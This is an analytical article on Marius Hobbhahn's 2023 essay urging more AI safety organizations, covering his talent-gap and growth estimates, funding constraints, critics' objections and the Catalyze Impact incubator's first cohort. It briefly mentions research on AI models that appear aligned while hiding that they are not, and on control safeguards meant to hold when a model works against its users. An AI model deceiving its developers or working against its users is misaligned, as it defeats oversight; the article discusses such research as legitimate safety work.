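# Marius Hobbhahn's case that there should be more AI safety organizations

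## The 2023 argument: more capable applicants than jobs

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as systems that act against their developers' wishes. On 21 September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn published the essay *There should be more AI safety orgs* on the discussion site LessWrong and on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He argued that far more people could do useful safety work than employers were hiring, and that the remedy was to found new organizations.

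Hobbhahn was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen and, according to his CV, had worked part-time for the forecasting group Epoch. In May 2023 he cofounded Apollo Research, a London organization that tests whether AI models are deceptive, meaning that they appear aligned with their developers' aims while hiding that they are not. *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) gives a starting team of eight. By September Apollo was hiring, and Hobbhahn called the essay "certainly biased" because someone who had just started such an organization obviously thought there was a gap to fill.

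He estimated that the field had 100 to 500 full-time staff. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had estimated about 400, with no more than about 30 at any one employer. Newcomers entered through training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs them with research mentors, and ARENA and MLAB, which teach the engineering. Outside the AI companies, most of the money came from a handful of philanthropic funders. According to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, in 2023 Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) $4.3 million. The FTX Future Fund had given about $32 million between February and August 2022, then closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt.

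### The premises

Hobbhahn's argument comes down to four claims:

1. AI safety organizations and training programmes turn away many people who could do useful work.
2. The existing organizations grow too slowly to employ those people.
3. Independent research on a grant, the usual alternative to a job, suits only a few of them.
4. A new organization that fails costs little, because most of its staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety.

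Hobbhahn wrote that under most normal circumstances it is much smarter to join an existing organization, find a mentor there and help it grow from within than to found a new one. Near the end of the essay, he still advised people who already had a safety job to stay where they were in nearly all cases. His argument therefore depends on AI safety in 2023 being an exception, and the four claims are his reasons for thinking it was.

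Hobbhahn's evidence on rejections began with Apollo's own hiring. He gave no counts because the round was still open, but he thought the applications alone could supply "a handful of new orgs". In the advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, Apollo planned to make one to three offers for work on the inner workings of models and two to four for work on testing their behaviour, or seven at most. Hobbhahn said many of the applicants already worked at companies like Google or Meta or could get jobs there. He expected better-known employers to be rejecting even stronger people. He also thought the field was undercounting engineers at technology companies who worried about AI and would take a safety job, but would not give up a salary to work alone.

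Two months later Hobbhahn described the same market from the applicant's side, in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). In 2022 he had listed five or six employers and estimated that he had a 5% to 20% chance at each and about a 50% chance of at least one offer. He reached several final rounds but got no offers. By November 2023 he had run perhaps 70 to 100 interviews and reported "way more good applicants than positions", with probably more than 100 applications per post at most technology companies that work on AI safety.

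This testimony is useful, but it supports less than it might seem to, because a hundred applications are little evidence of how many applicants are capable. Hobbhahn also thought that every employer who rejected him had chosen correctly, and that hiring in the field was mostly meritocratic. Those views are compatible with the essay, because an employer with one vacancy can pick the best candidate and still turn away four good ones. But they mean his complaint is that there are too few jobs, which better hiring would not fix.

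Employers in most industries expect new staff to contribute little for the first few months and treat training them as an investment. AI safety organizations, however, could insist on hiring people who would be useful from the first day. Hobbhahn thought this was convenient for the organizations but a bad sign for the field.

Hobbhahn offered some guesses about why nobody had created the extra places. Funding had shrunk after FTX collapsed, and few people could both run an organization and direct research. Past bets had also made funders cautious. Coefficient Giving had made a large early grant to OpenAI, which went on to become one of the leading developers of AI. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had grown quickly and then shrunk again, though Hobbhahn counted it as mostly a success because at worst it had trained a lot of good researchers. As a result, funders might be waiting for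 good proposals while possible founders saw how tight money was and held back.

Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid". Almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. In his experience, women were less willing than men to try it, though he noted that this was anecdotal. Many people work better in a team. Grants were also hard to get because the LTFF, which funded much of this work, was short of money.

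The argument depends most on Hobbhahn's claim about failure, which lets him recommend founding organizations while expecting many of them to fail. Even if more than half did, he thought the opportunity cost (what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved) was minimal. Without the new organization, most of its staff would not be working on safety, and some might join teams doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If it closed, they could apply elsewhere with a year's experience. He had heard the worry that new organizations would keep talent from the big AI companies' safety teams, which needed it. He answered that staff are free to leave, and that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI can attract them with more money, status, computing power and mentors.

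This argument is persuasive for junior staff, provided the claim about rejections is true, but weaker for founders. Hobbhahn wrote that the big laboratories typically hire the people with enough experience to have a good research agenda, and someone who could work at one gives up real safety work by founding an organization. The argument about staff also doesn't show that little was lost by funding an organization that failed, since the same grant could have gone to an existing one.

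### A gap of 2 to 20 times

Hobbhahn's best guess was that the talent gap, the number of people who could contribute for each available paid position, was between 2 and 20. The low figure includes only people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, while the high figure includes those who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring.

He said he had no solid methodology and would love someone to do a proper estimate. He based the range on his impressions of the applications to Apollo, the people SERI MATS and Redwood's courses had turned down, and the people rejected by Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere who he felt "should clearly be hired by someone". He had also seen SERI MATS graduates struggle to find full-time work, met machine-learning engineers who wanted to switch fields but could not, and talked to people who were hiring but had to reject candidates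 for lack of money or mentors. He withheld the underlying numbers because they would have revealed information he was not comfortable sharing.

Adding these impressions together counts some people more than once. Someone rejected by SERI MATS, Redwood, Anthropic and Apollo in the same year would look like four wasted candidates instead of one. After Hobbhahn's own job search in 2022, every employer on his list would have had him on file as a good rejected applicant. This overlap probably inflates the estimate, though nobody can say by how much without the applicants' names. The top of the range also assumes a supply of mentors that the field may not have had.

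A range of 2 to 20 suitable people per job is too wide to plan with. A ratio of 2 would have meant 14 suitable people for Apollo's seven possible jobs, which is ordinary competition in many professions, while a ratio of 20 would have meant 140. Hobbhahn named one benchmark that outsiders could check. He wanted at least half of all SERI MATS participants to be hired immediately after the programme, and wrote that the field was not even close.

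### How fast the field would have to grow

Hobbhahn called his next step "fairly speculative". He supposed that making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which he put at 130,000 people, or the Apollo Moon programme, which he put at 400,000. Starting from 100 to 500 staff, the field would then need to grow by a factor of between 260 (130,000 ÷ 500) and 4,000 (400,000 ÷ 100). He rounded this to 1,000, or three tenfold steps, and allowed for a fourth if the problem was harder than either project.

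The deadline of around 2040 was the latest public median forecast for transformative AI from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Three tenfold steps in roughly 15 years would be one every five years. Hobbhahn shortened this to one every two years, partly because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. He also wanted the first two steps within three to five years, so that people would have time to build expertise and do research that takes a long time to produce results.

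A field that grows tenfold every *n* years has a yearly growth rate of 10^(1/*n*) − 1. The three speeds Hobbhahn discussed give the following results for a field that starts with 300 staff, the middle of his range.

| Tenfold growth every | Yearly growth | Staff after two years | Staff after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% | 750 | 1,900 |
| 4 years | 78% | 950 | 3,000 |
| 2 years | 216% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

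Hobbhahn acknowledged that a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years. He thought only tenfold growth in two years "probably requires more orgs". For slower growth, he made the weaker argument that it would be unwise to rely on the existing organizations growing on schedule.

The strong version of the case requires growth of 216% a year. The earlier deadline accounts for only part of that, since three tenfold steps between 2023 and 2033 amount to doubling each year. The rest comes from wanting most of the growth at the start. Hobbhahn defended that preference against people who would rather save the money for an "end game" close to the arrival of transformative AI. He argued that research on current systems already gives useful feedback, and that anyone who plans to spend heavily in the last year will need trained people to fund.

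Hobbhahn may have conceded too much to the existing organizations. McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that each organization added the same number of staff every year from its founding, but at that rate tenfold growth takes more than nine years. Even the slowest growth in the table is twice the historical rate, and McAleese's recount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), found only about 1,100 people. New organizations had also accounted for much of the earlier growth. Nine of the groups in McAleese's 2022 data, including Anthropic, dated from 2021 or 2022, and together they had 69 of the roughly 240 researchers. Hobbhahn did not use this evidence, though it supports his conclusion better than the comparison with wartime physics does.

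### The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons

The headcounts he borrowed are about right, but most of the people in them were not doing research. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310. Most of these employees built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most. Construction at Hanford continued despite losing a fifth of its workers in an average month, which no research team could do.

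To reach 2,000 people, a field of 100 to 500 would need to grow by a factor of 4 to 20. The 2,000 figure is too low for the whole scientific effort, since physicists also worked on the bomb at universities such as Columbia and Chicago, but the growth factor is still far below 1,000. The argument still holds with a smaller target, because growing from 300 to 3,000 people within two years would already match the fastest rate in the table. However, the smaller target removes the reason to expect two more tenfold increases after that.

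The Moon programme is an awkward precedent for a different reason. NASA expanded it mostly by hiring organizations that already existed. The number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. That is tenfold growth in five years, the slowest of Hobbhahn's three speeds, and NASA's budget rose from $500 million to $5.2 billion over the same period. Between 80% and 90% of the budget went on contracts with companies, universities and other outside suppliers; IBM, for instance, supplied the instruments for the Saturn rocket, as American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* records. At the peak, industry employed 390,000 people on NASA's work and universities employed 10,000, according to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*.

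This can be read in Hobbhahn's favour, since NASA spread the work over many employers and AI safety in 2023 had no equivalent of the aerospace industry to hand contracts to, so somebody would have had to build one. But the history doesn't support the idea that a field grows a thousandfold through small new organizations. The Manhattan Project went from little more than theory on paper to its peak in 22 months, faster than anything Hobbhahn proposed. Both projects had a government willing to pay. At the $100,000 to $300,000 per person per year that he suggested for new groups, 3,000 people would cost $300 million to $900 million a year. The three main philanthropic funders spent a total of about $80 million in 2023.

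### What he wanted people to do

Hobbhahn suggested a modest start, in which two to five people would work together for half a year on independent funding to see whether they got on and could find a good agenda. If that worked, they could make the group permanent, and otherwise they should disband with "no hard feelings". He thought SERI MATS was a good place to try this because it gathered able people without asking for a long commitment. A group could start without an original idea by replicating or extending other people's experiments, or by asking established organizations for projects they wanted to hand over. He wrote that many people were "lurking", unwilling to found something but ready to join as soon as one person committed to it.

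To handle the paperwork, Hobbhahn suggested fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity hosts a new group and manages its money. Apollo had started this way under Rethink Priorities, a research organization. He said founders could also raise venture capital if their research could lead to a product, as long as they were honest with investors about their goals. He also asked for a short, standard list of steps for founding an AI safety organization, and said he might write one himself.

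Hobbhahn's main request to funders was a "starter package" of seed funding that a small team could get quickly. The essay gives two versions. In the discussion of funding, a group of up to five gets $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover salaries, computing, food, office and equipment. In the closing recommendations, five people get $250,000 to $500,000 in total for six months. That is equivalent to $100,000 to $200,000 per person per year, so the two versions differ only in their upper limits. The first could reach $1.5 million for a team of five.

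These sums were not unusual. By McAleese's figures, the median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Coefficient Giving, but only $25,000 at the LTFF. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded Apollo itself a startup grant of $1,535,480. Hobbhahn was asking for speed and a public signal that the money was available. He was "pretty sure" that more people would try to start a group if Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a fast process for such packages.

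## Objections in 2023: money, managers, mentors and research ideas

Hobbhahn answered five objections in the essay: that the field lacked research agendas, mentors or operations staff, that new organizations could do harm, and that only a few exceptional people mattered. Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum focused more on money and managers, and those objections proved harder to answer.

### Money and the people who assess grants

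Hobbhahn titled his discussion of money "The funding exists (maybe?)". He guessed that the large philanthropic funders would back new groups that met their standards, though he did not know what those standards were.

In the EA Forum comments on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Thomas Kwa replied that money was the bottleneck. He said the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was not hiring because it lacked funds, and FAR AI, another research group, would hire only one research engineer in the next few months. Fewer than half of the latest SERI MATS participants had won grants for independent research. Hobbhahn had told founders they could apply to 5 to 10 funders connected with effective altruism, but Kwa counted only two that could pay for anything large, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

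Vaidehi Agarwalla objected that an organization's inability to hire shows a shortage of money only if its work is good enough to deserve more. Kwa first answered that CAIS and FAR AI had both produced several impressive papers. He later added to his original comment that their impact was too uncertain to conclude "with certainty" that money was the bottleneck. Both groups also had substantial donors. Coefficient Giving had awarded CAIS $4 million in April 2023, and FAR AI was among the recipients of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round that year, which totaled about $13 million according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Kwa's examples are therefore evidence that established groups could not grow as fast as they wanted, which is a milder problem than he first described.

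Five days after the essay appeared, Ajeya Cotra wrote that AI safety was a top priority at Coefficient Giving and that the organization wanted to spend more on it, possibly including grants to new organizations. However, she was the only person there whose main job was funding technical safety research, and she had no team. She had started in November 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX. Since then, renewals and referrals had taken up much of her time. She had chosen not to invite open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

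Cotra also had reservations about funding new organizations. In her colleagues' experience, seed funding often led to complications that grants for academic research or career changes did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Coefficient Giving therefore applied a "different and higher bar" to a person founding an organization than to the same person seeking money to retrain. Cotra was very uncertain how to handle seed grants, and each one took more of her time because there was no settled policy.

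Applicants cannot easily tell whether a fund is short of money or short of people to assess grants, since both lead to delays and rejections. Another donation lets a fund with more good proposals than money support another group, but a fund that has money and nobody to read the proposals must hire someone before the donation can help.

Skoglund and Jona (2023) drew this distinction in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey based mostly on anecdotes and forum posts. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF fund manager who comments as Linch, had discussed the funders one by one in the EA Forum thread. Together with Cotra's comment, these accounts suggest that the funders had different problems.

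| Funder | What limited its grants in autumn 2023 | Prospects for a new organization |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | One person assessing technical research | A higher bar than for other grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Zhang's guess: trouble hiring grantmakers, and an uncertain donor | Better than in 2022, since total giving was rising from $18 million to an expected $30–42 million |
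| LTFF | A gap of about $450,000 a month, and no clear strategy | Lower priority than individual researchers and existing grantees |
| Smaller funders in the same movement | Zhang's impression: too little technical expertise or nerve | Poor without Coefficient Giving's backing |

The LTFF had the clearest shortage of money. Zhang projected a six-month gap of $2.7 million, enough for five to ten of Hobbhahn's $250,000 to $500,000 starter packages. But Zhang expected that even if the LTFF doubled its fundraising, it would fund individual researchers just below its current standard and existing grantees before most new organizations. The LTFF also seems to have been short of assessors. One commenter on LessWrong had waited about ten weeks for a rejection without questions or feedback, and another said the fund had told them it was overwhelmed.

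Other evidence of a shortage of money has the weakness Agarwalla identified. Skoglund and Jona reported about 600 applications to Lightspeed Grants and 500 to the Nonlinear Network, two small new funders, but cautioned that nobody outside the funders knew how many of the unsuccessful proposals were good enough. They also cited John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Relying mostly on word of mouth, he wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had complained for years of too few good projects, but that the situation had reversed within a month or two.

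In the 2023 EA Forum thread *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?*, a staff member at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities, wrote that funders had offered the organization money for AI work many times, but that it had no plans to work on AI regardless of funding.

Coefficient Giving's shortage of assessors was partly its own choice. Tom Barnes was surprised that so few people were making its grants, given that it had awarded more than $300 million to reduce AI risk. Zhang was not sure that it was trying hard to hire, and noted that people there who could presumably do the job well had moved to other projects. It was recruiting by October, when Skoglund and Jona counted 16 openings across its work on global catastrophic risks. A tally of 2024 grants posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its AI safety spending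 at $63.6 million, up from about $46 million in 2023. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million. Including the LTFF's $4 million, the three funders gave about $81 million, almost the same as in 2023.

Hobbhahn told Kwa that he had heard mixed messages. Applicants found money tight, while larger funders said they wanted to spend serious amounts on AI safety. Cotra's comment explains how these could both be true. It also helps Hobbhahn's proposal in one respect, because one of her difficulties was the lack of a standard policy, and a fixed sum on standard terms takes less time to assess than a bespoke grant.

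A fast process would have required Coefficient Giving to drop its caution about inexperienced founders, and Hobbhahn thought it made sense to fund "a fairly junior group" for a year. His claim that little is lost when an organization fails also leaves out the grantmaker's time. When one person assesses every large technical proposal, spending a week on a five-person start-up leaves a week less for other applications.

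### Managers

Ben West guessed that most people who could found an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn had already said that this was the better choice for most people. He replied that the choice depended on how much managing they would get to do, whether an existing organization would let them pursue their research agenda, and how fast the field had to grow. He agreed that West's path was probably better if a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 people between them could solve the problem. But he thought existing groups were hiring so slowly that a manager could build a team faster by starting a new one.

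West asked why that should be so. The standard assumption is that a large company is as likely to grow by 10% as a small one, which would mean ten new jobs at a company of 100 people and one at a company of ten. West acknowledged some dispute about whether growth is independent of size, but knew of no evidence that small companies generally add more people than large ones. West could imagine reasons why AI safety might be different and asked which ones Hobbhahn had in mind. As of September 2026, the thread under *There should be more AI safety orgs* contained no answer.

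One possible answer is that the field had hardly any large organizations, and West's rule would matter more if some had hundreds of staff. McAleese estimated in 2022 that no employer had more than about 30 technical safety researchers. An employer of that size would add about eight people a year if it grew at 28%, McAleese's annual growth rate for the whole field. Apollo, with a starting team of eight, was planning up to seven offers in a single hiring round. West's rule also describes companies that already exist, so it leaves out the jobs a founder creates by starting a new one.

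Kwa's evidence is a bigger problem for Hobbhahn's reply. If CAIS and FAR AI were hiring slowly because they lacked money, a donor could have funded jobs there instead of at a new organization, without having to pay for a new management team. Hobbhahn's point about slow hiring therefore supports starting new organizations only where something other than money limited hiring at existing ones.

Magdalena Wache suggested what that might be. She had once thought that new organizations were a poor idea, because existing ones already had managers and administrative systems and gave people more colleagues to work with. After talking to a few people at safety organizations, she concluded that expansion was much harder than it looked:

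- Larger organizations are harder to manage, and growth does not necessarily save much administrative work.
- Coordination takes more effort with more people, so a big organization is slower to change direction.
- The teams share a reputation, so one team's mistake can damage the others.

Wache saw the same drawbacks in ordinary companies, which often push staff to work longer hours instead of hiring more part-time people. Her reasons are plausible, but she was reporting a few conversations, and many companies manage far more than 30 people. These reasons better explain why one organization should not employ the whole field than why so many organizations stayed so small.

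Another commenter, Denis, proposed treating expansion as a project of its own. A group of 100 that wanted to double in size might assign 20 people, most of them fairly senior, to recruit and train newcomers for the next few years. They would start with 10 to 20 senior recruits, who could coach others after three to six months. Denis thought this would avoid the years that a new organization needs to build credibility with decision-makers. This is a reasonable alternative to Hobbhahn's plan, but it is harder for a small employer. At the same ratio, a safety team of 30 would have to take six people away from research, probably its best mentors.

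West also assumed that capable founders could get management jobs, but some could not. One LessWrong commenter had led a machine-learning team and spent a year and a half on independent safety research while applying unsuccessfully to many organizations. He wanted to found his own and thought he had enough ideas to keep a handful of employees busy. He later added that his comment had led to a good position. This supports Hobbhahn's claim that employers were overlooking capable people, although the job was at somebody else's organization. Shay Ben Moshe noted that many people live in countries with no AI safety organization and cannot or do not want to move.

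The shortage of managers may affect new organizations as much as old ones. In the later EA Forum thread *Ambitious Impact launches a for profit accelerator instead*, a commenter had heard that research management was the bottleneck in technical safety. If so, a new organization would compete with the others for the same few people. Hobbhahn thought good management mostly required making it a priority, and recommended books and practice. He described his own management experience as "very limited".

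### Research ideas and mentors

Some critics thought the field needed good research agendas, and people able to lead them, more than it needed organizations. Hobbhahn called this technically true but not quite right. People usually learned to lead research through years in academia or under a mentor, but he thought others could learn by doing. He knew many people who had never led research but whom he judged competent to run an agenda for 3 to 10 people, although they would make mistakes at first. Until they had ideas of their own, they could spend a year or so replicating and extending other people's work.

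He also mentioned two junior researchers whose ideas he would have funded with $500,000 or more for a year. One worked on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, and the other on detecting hidden knowledge in a model. The second was research lead at Cadenza Labs, which had formed at SERI MATS. A colleague there replied that the team broadly agreed with the essay and was looking for money. Both researchers are good examples of junior people with research agendas, but they do not show that a group can begin without an agenda.

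A commenter addressed as Joe wrote a long criticism of this advice to Catalyze Impact, which announced an incubator for AI safety organizations in 2023. He supported the incubator but thought Hobbhahn's reply had the wrong emphasis. In his view, Hobbhahn gave founders a choice between having a great agenda and working on someone else's, and left out the option of taking time to understand the problem more deeply and look for new approaches. He wrote that this might involve some replication, but that replication should not be the purpose.

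The commenter blamed short grants for part of this. A team with six months of funding that tries something risky may have nothing to show when the money runs out, so it has a strong reason to choose familiar work. He thought two years of guaranteed funding was a more realistic minimum for exploration. Alternatively, a funder could give the organization a short grant but promise to support its staff for longer.

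He also expected that making organizations easier to found would mostly produce more of the kinds that were already easiest to found. Since one organization could be a hundred times as valuable as another, and some could do harm, he preferred a great organization created slowly to a mediocre one created quickly. Catalyze thanked him for some valid points and said it would consider them.

At the rates in Hobbhahn's closing recommendation, funding five people for two years would cost $1 million to $2 million, four times as much as his six-month package, so a funder with a fixed budget could back only a quarter as many groups. Hobbhahn's shorter grants make sense for finding out whether people work well together, but he also wanted the group to find a good agenda in those six months, and the criticism of that is convincing. His plan would probably have trained people and given them jobs while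 producing more research of the kind that already existed.

This also weakens Hobbhahn's answer to West, which was that a founder might need a new organization to pursue an agenda that no existing one would accept. That reason does not apply to a group that starts by replicating other people's experiments, and its founder could do the same work as an employee.

Hobbhahn agreed that the shortage of mentors was a huge bottleneck, but wrote that "great mentors don't fall from the sky". Every senior researcher had once been junior, and some newcomers to AI safety had already managed people in other fields. Many experienced researchers worked at the large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on lots of beginners. He argued that new organizations would give people a place to learn to mentor.

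This may well be true over several years, but a team of beginners still needs help in its first year. Hobbhahn's upper estimate of the talent gap depends on that help being available. Founding an organization also does not free experienced researchers at the AI companies to help, unless some of them leave to join it, and he advised against leaving in nearly all cases.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *There should be more AI safety orgs* thought Hobbhahn had neglected universities, which already had people whose job was to supervise beginners. The commenter listed safety groups at MIT, Berkeley, New York University and Cambridge. About 75% of AI publications came from the education sector, so there was plenty of room for more such groups. But the commenter conceded that perhaps only professors could found them, which makes this a poor option for most of the people Hobbhahn had in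 mind.

### Operations, harmful side effects and the best few people

Before founding Apollo, Hobbhahn worried about finding operations staff, who handle tasks such as finance and recruitment, but by September 2023 he no longer did. He thought effective altruist organizations had struggled to fill these posts because they made the work sound unattractive, and that plenty of good candidates wanted to enter AI safety. Fiscal sponsors and Impact Ops, a new support organization, could also help. His evidence comes mainly from one group, which had a host charity and a large startup grant, but none of the main critics in either thread based their objection on operations.

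A more serious objection was that a safety organization might speed up AI. Hobbhahn agreed that the risk was real and called for caution in funding. In 2023 he believed that an organization with less than about $50 million probably could not train models close to the most advanced ones, so most new groups would be too small to compete. He recognized that safety research could still help developers, for instance when researchers build AI agents to test them. He recommended that groups consult trusted outsiders, be selective about what they publish, and choose leaders with a record of caring about safety.

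The $50 million threshold is reassuring about an organization's first year, but not about what it might later become. A commenter on Catalyze's announcement wrote that all the leading AI companies seemed to have begun as attempts to found safety organizations. Another disputed this, saying that Anthropic had openly planned to build large models from the start and that DeepMind did not look like a safety organization either. Catalyze said it would select founders for their values and help them write charters, choose legal structures and vet investors. These precautions matter most for groups that follow Hobbhahn's suggestion to raise venture capital, since their investors will eventually expect a product.

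One LessWrong commenter saw every additional independent organization as another point of failure, which might leak hazardous information or accidentally advance AI capabilities. The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, in which many groups can each take a risky step alone and the most optimistic may take it even when all the others judge it unwise. The commenter proposed placing new teams under existing organizations, which would control them fully and limit their access to dangerous findings. This would give a few leaders more control, but it would also bring back the problems Wache described, since the leaders would have more teams to manage and every team would share the parent's reputation.

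Finally, some people told Hobbhahn that a few exceptional researchers would produce most of the value and already had jobs. He replied that a field of 100 to 500 people was probably too small even if few could contribute, that the best researchers would achieve more with teams around them, and that nobody could reliably predict who those researchers would be. He also argued that a highly unequal distribution of value looks much the same at any scale, so the objection could justify stopping at 500 people, 10,000 or a million.

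The last reply shows that the objection doesn't establish how big the field should be, but not that the next hire would be worth the cost. That depends on how well employers can pick the best applicants. Another LessWrong commenter wondered why some safety jobs paid so much if suitable applicants were plentiful. One explanation is that employers were competing for a few people they considered much better than the rest. Hobbhahn thought hiring was mostly meritocratic, which makes it harder to argue that employers were overlooking exceptional people. His career is better evidence for his side, since he cofounded Apollo within about a year of his unsuccessful job search.

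## What was founded afterwards, and how the incubators fared

Hobbhahn hoped that people would start groups once somebody committed to it and money was easier to get. An incubator goes further by looking for founders, introducing them to each other and helping them raise money. Catalyze Impact, whose 2023 announcement drew some of the criticism about founding organizations too quickly, has published its plan, its targets and results from its first programme. Its record is therefore a useful test of whether a programme can deliberately produce AI safety organizations.

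### Catalyze's plan and its money

Lightspeed Grants gave Catalyze Impact $30,000 in August 2023, a month before Hobbhahn's essay appeared, so the essay did not cause Catalyze's founding. Alexandra Bos, who started the organization, had spent months comparing ways to build up the field. She and her cofounders, Kay Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád, reached nearly the same diagnosis as Hobbhahn and set it out in a funding application later that year. Catalyze's board included Magdalena Wache, who had argued in a comment on Hobbhahn's essay that expanding an organization was harder than it looked.

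Catalyze Impact modelled the programme on Charity Entrepreneurship's. Participants would spend a month online, learning how to run a research organization and trying out possible cofounders on joint assignments. They would then spend two months in London, settling into teams and building their organizations with help from mentors. Catalyze wanted to pair researchers who had an idea for an organization with people who had run projects or companies, and planned to have outside experts judge the research proposals.

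To fund new organizations, Catalyze Impact invited people who could give at least $15,000 a year to join a donor circle for nonprofits, and people who could invest at least $20,000 a year to join a separate network for companies. Each nonprofit round would present three to six proposals, and Catalyze thought $50,000 to $300,000 could launch an organization. Donors could choose which proposals to fund or let an expert decide, but they were not obliged to give.

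Catalyze's full plan cost $635,000 for up to 20 participants. Nearly half of that was for accommodation and stipends of about $2,400 a month. Catalyze said it would try to run a smaller version if it raised at least $260,000. By mid-2024 it had about $130,000, which it considered enough for "an adjusted version". The programme, planned for early 2024, began that November.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS (formerly SERI MATS), provided $15,000 of the roughly $16,000 that Catalyze raised on Manifund, a site for funding small projects. He wrote that many MATS participants wanted to found organizations, but most had no business experience and little access to suitable cofounders. He also doubted there was enough senior research talent to support many new research organizations right away, and recommended a small trial first. Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and acknowledged that funders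 might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved.

### The first eleven organizations

More than 200 people applied to Catalyze Impact's pilot, which ended in February 2025. Catalyze Impact then introduced eleven organizations, along with their founders and the funding they sought.

| Organization | What it set out to do | Founders listed | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards against harmful AI agents | 2 | $400,000 |
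| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed group | Build tools that automate safety research | 1 | $400,000 |
| Lyra Research | Use AI agents to do safety research | 1 | $100,000 |
| Luthien | Turn research on controlling AI into usable software | 1 | $500,000 |
| TamperSec | Protect AI chips from physical tampering | 1 | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Record mouse brains in order to model them on computers | 3 | No sum given |
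| More Light | Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | 1 | About $700,000 |
| Live Theory | Develop new methods for safety research | 1 | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Test AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Test safety mechanisms borrowed from biology | 2 | 475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Train staff at AI companies to improve safety there | 2 | $264,000–532,000 |

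Seven of the eleven listed a single founder, which is a lot for a programme built around finding cofounders. Two of these founders, Thibodeau and Lyra Research's Ronak Mehta, both wanted to automate safety research and soon merged their groups to form Coordinal Research.

Catalyze cannot take full credit for all eleven. TamperSec's founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024, before the programme began, and also had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programmes. Soon after the pilot, TamperSec was advertising for two engineers and a business development lead.

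The cohort was more varied than the commenter addressed as Joe had expected quickly founded organizations to be. Luthien and Wiser Human both extended existing research on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its users. Live Theory, Aintelope and Netholabs were pursuing much less common ideas. But the three groups Catalyze later singled out as promising, and whose funding it reported, were Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal.

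### Results against the targets

Participants estimated that the programme had accelerated their work by about 11 months on average. At the end of the London phase, 85% said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These answers show that participants liked the programme, but they are weaker evidence of its effect, because each participant had to guess how an organization would have developed without it. Catalyze could have made a better comparison by counting how many of the people it rejected, out of about 200 applicants, founded an organization anyway.

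Catalyze had also set targets that outsiders can check. The most demanding was for at least 30% of the organizations, or four of the eleven, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. The early figures Catalyze reported in 2025 were far below $1 million: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal and $15,000 for Wiser Human.

The target was almost impossible to hit with a first round of funding because the groups were asking for too little. Nine of the eleven wanted about $700,000 or less. Even if every group had received all it asked for, only TamperSec and perhaps Netholabs would have passed $1 million. Catalyze's donor network, limited to around $300,000, could not have made up the difference. However, Catalyze had set the target for a $635,000 programme and had warned that a cheaper one might not attract the senior people most likely to build strong organizations.

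It may have done better on cofounders. The target was for at least 60% of participants to find a cofounder and still be working with them four months after the programme. Counting the Coordinal merger, 11 of the 16 founders in the table (69%) had a partner. That would meet the target if the other teams had also formed through the programme and stayed together, and if few participants left without founding anything. Four months is a short test, though. Mehta and Thibodeau passed it but separated in October 2025.

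Catalyze also wanted good research within two years, by early 2027, such as four papers presented at leading machine-learning conferences. Wiser Human has published a paper on how AI agents should raise concerns when a task conflicts with their rules. It says it spent all the money for that project on computing, mostly to run 60,000 tests, so the grant paid no salaries.

### Two organizations that closed

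Coordinal and Luthien had the most early money of the groups Catalyze highlighted, and both had closed by mid-2026. Founders who publish accounts of a closure are not a random sample, so the two cases are weak evidence of how many of the eleven will fail. They are better evidence of how much is lost when an organization fails, and Hobbhahn's argument depends most on that.

Mehta had finished MATS in autumn 2024 and left an engineering job that had little to do with safety. In an account of the closure, Coordinal Research's founder described Catalyze as a great place to work out how to build an organization. A first cofounder match ended in late January 2025, and the partnership with Thibodeau followed. Their eventual funder had turned down both of their pitches at Catalyze, but returned in April through an acquaintance at a shared office and invested $125,000.

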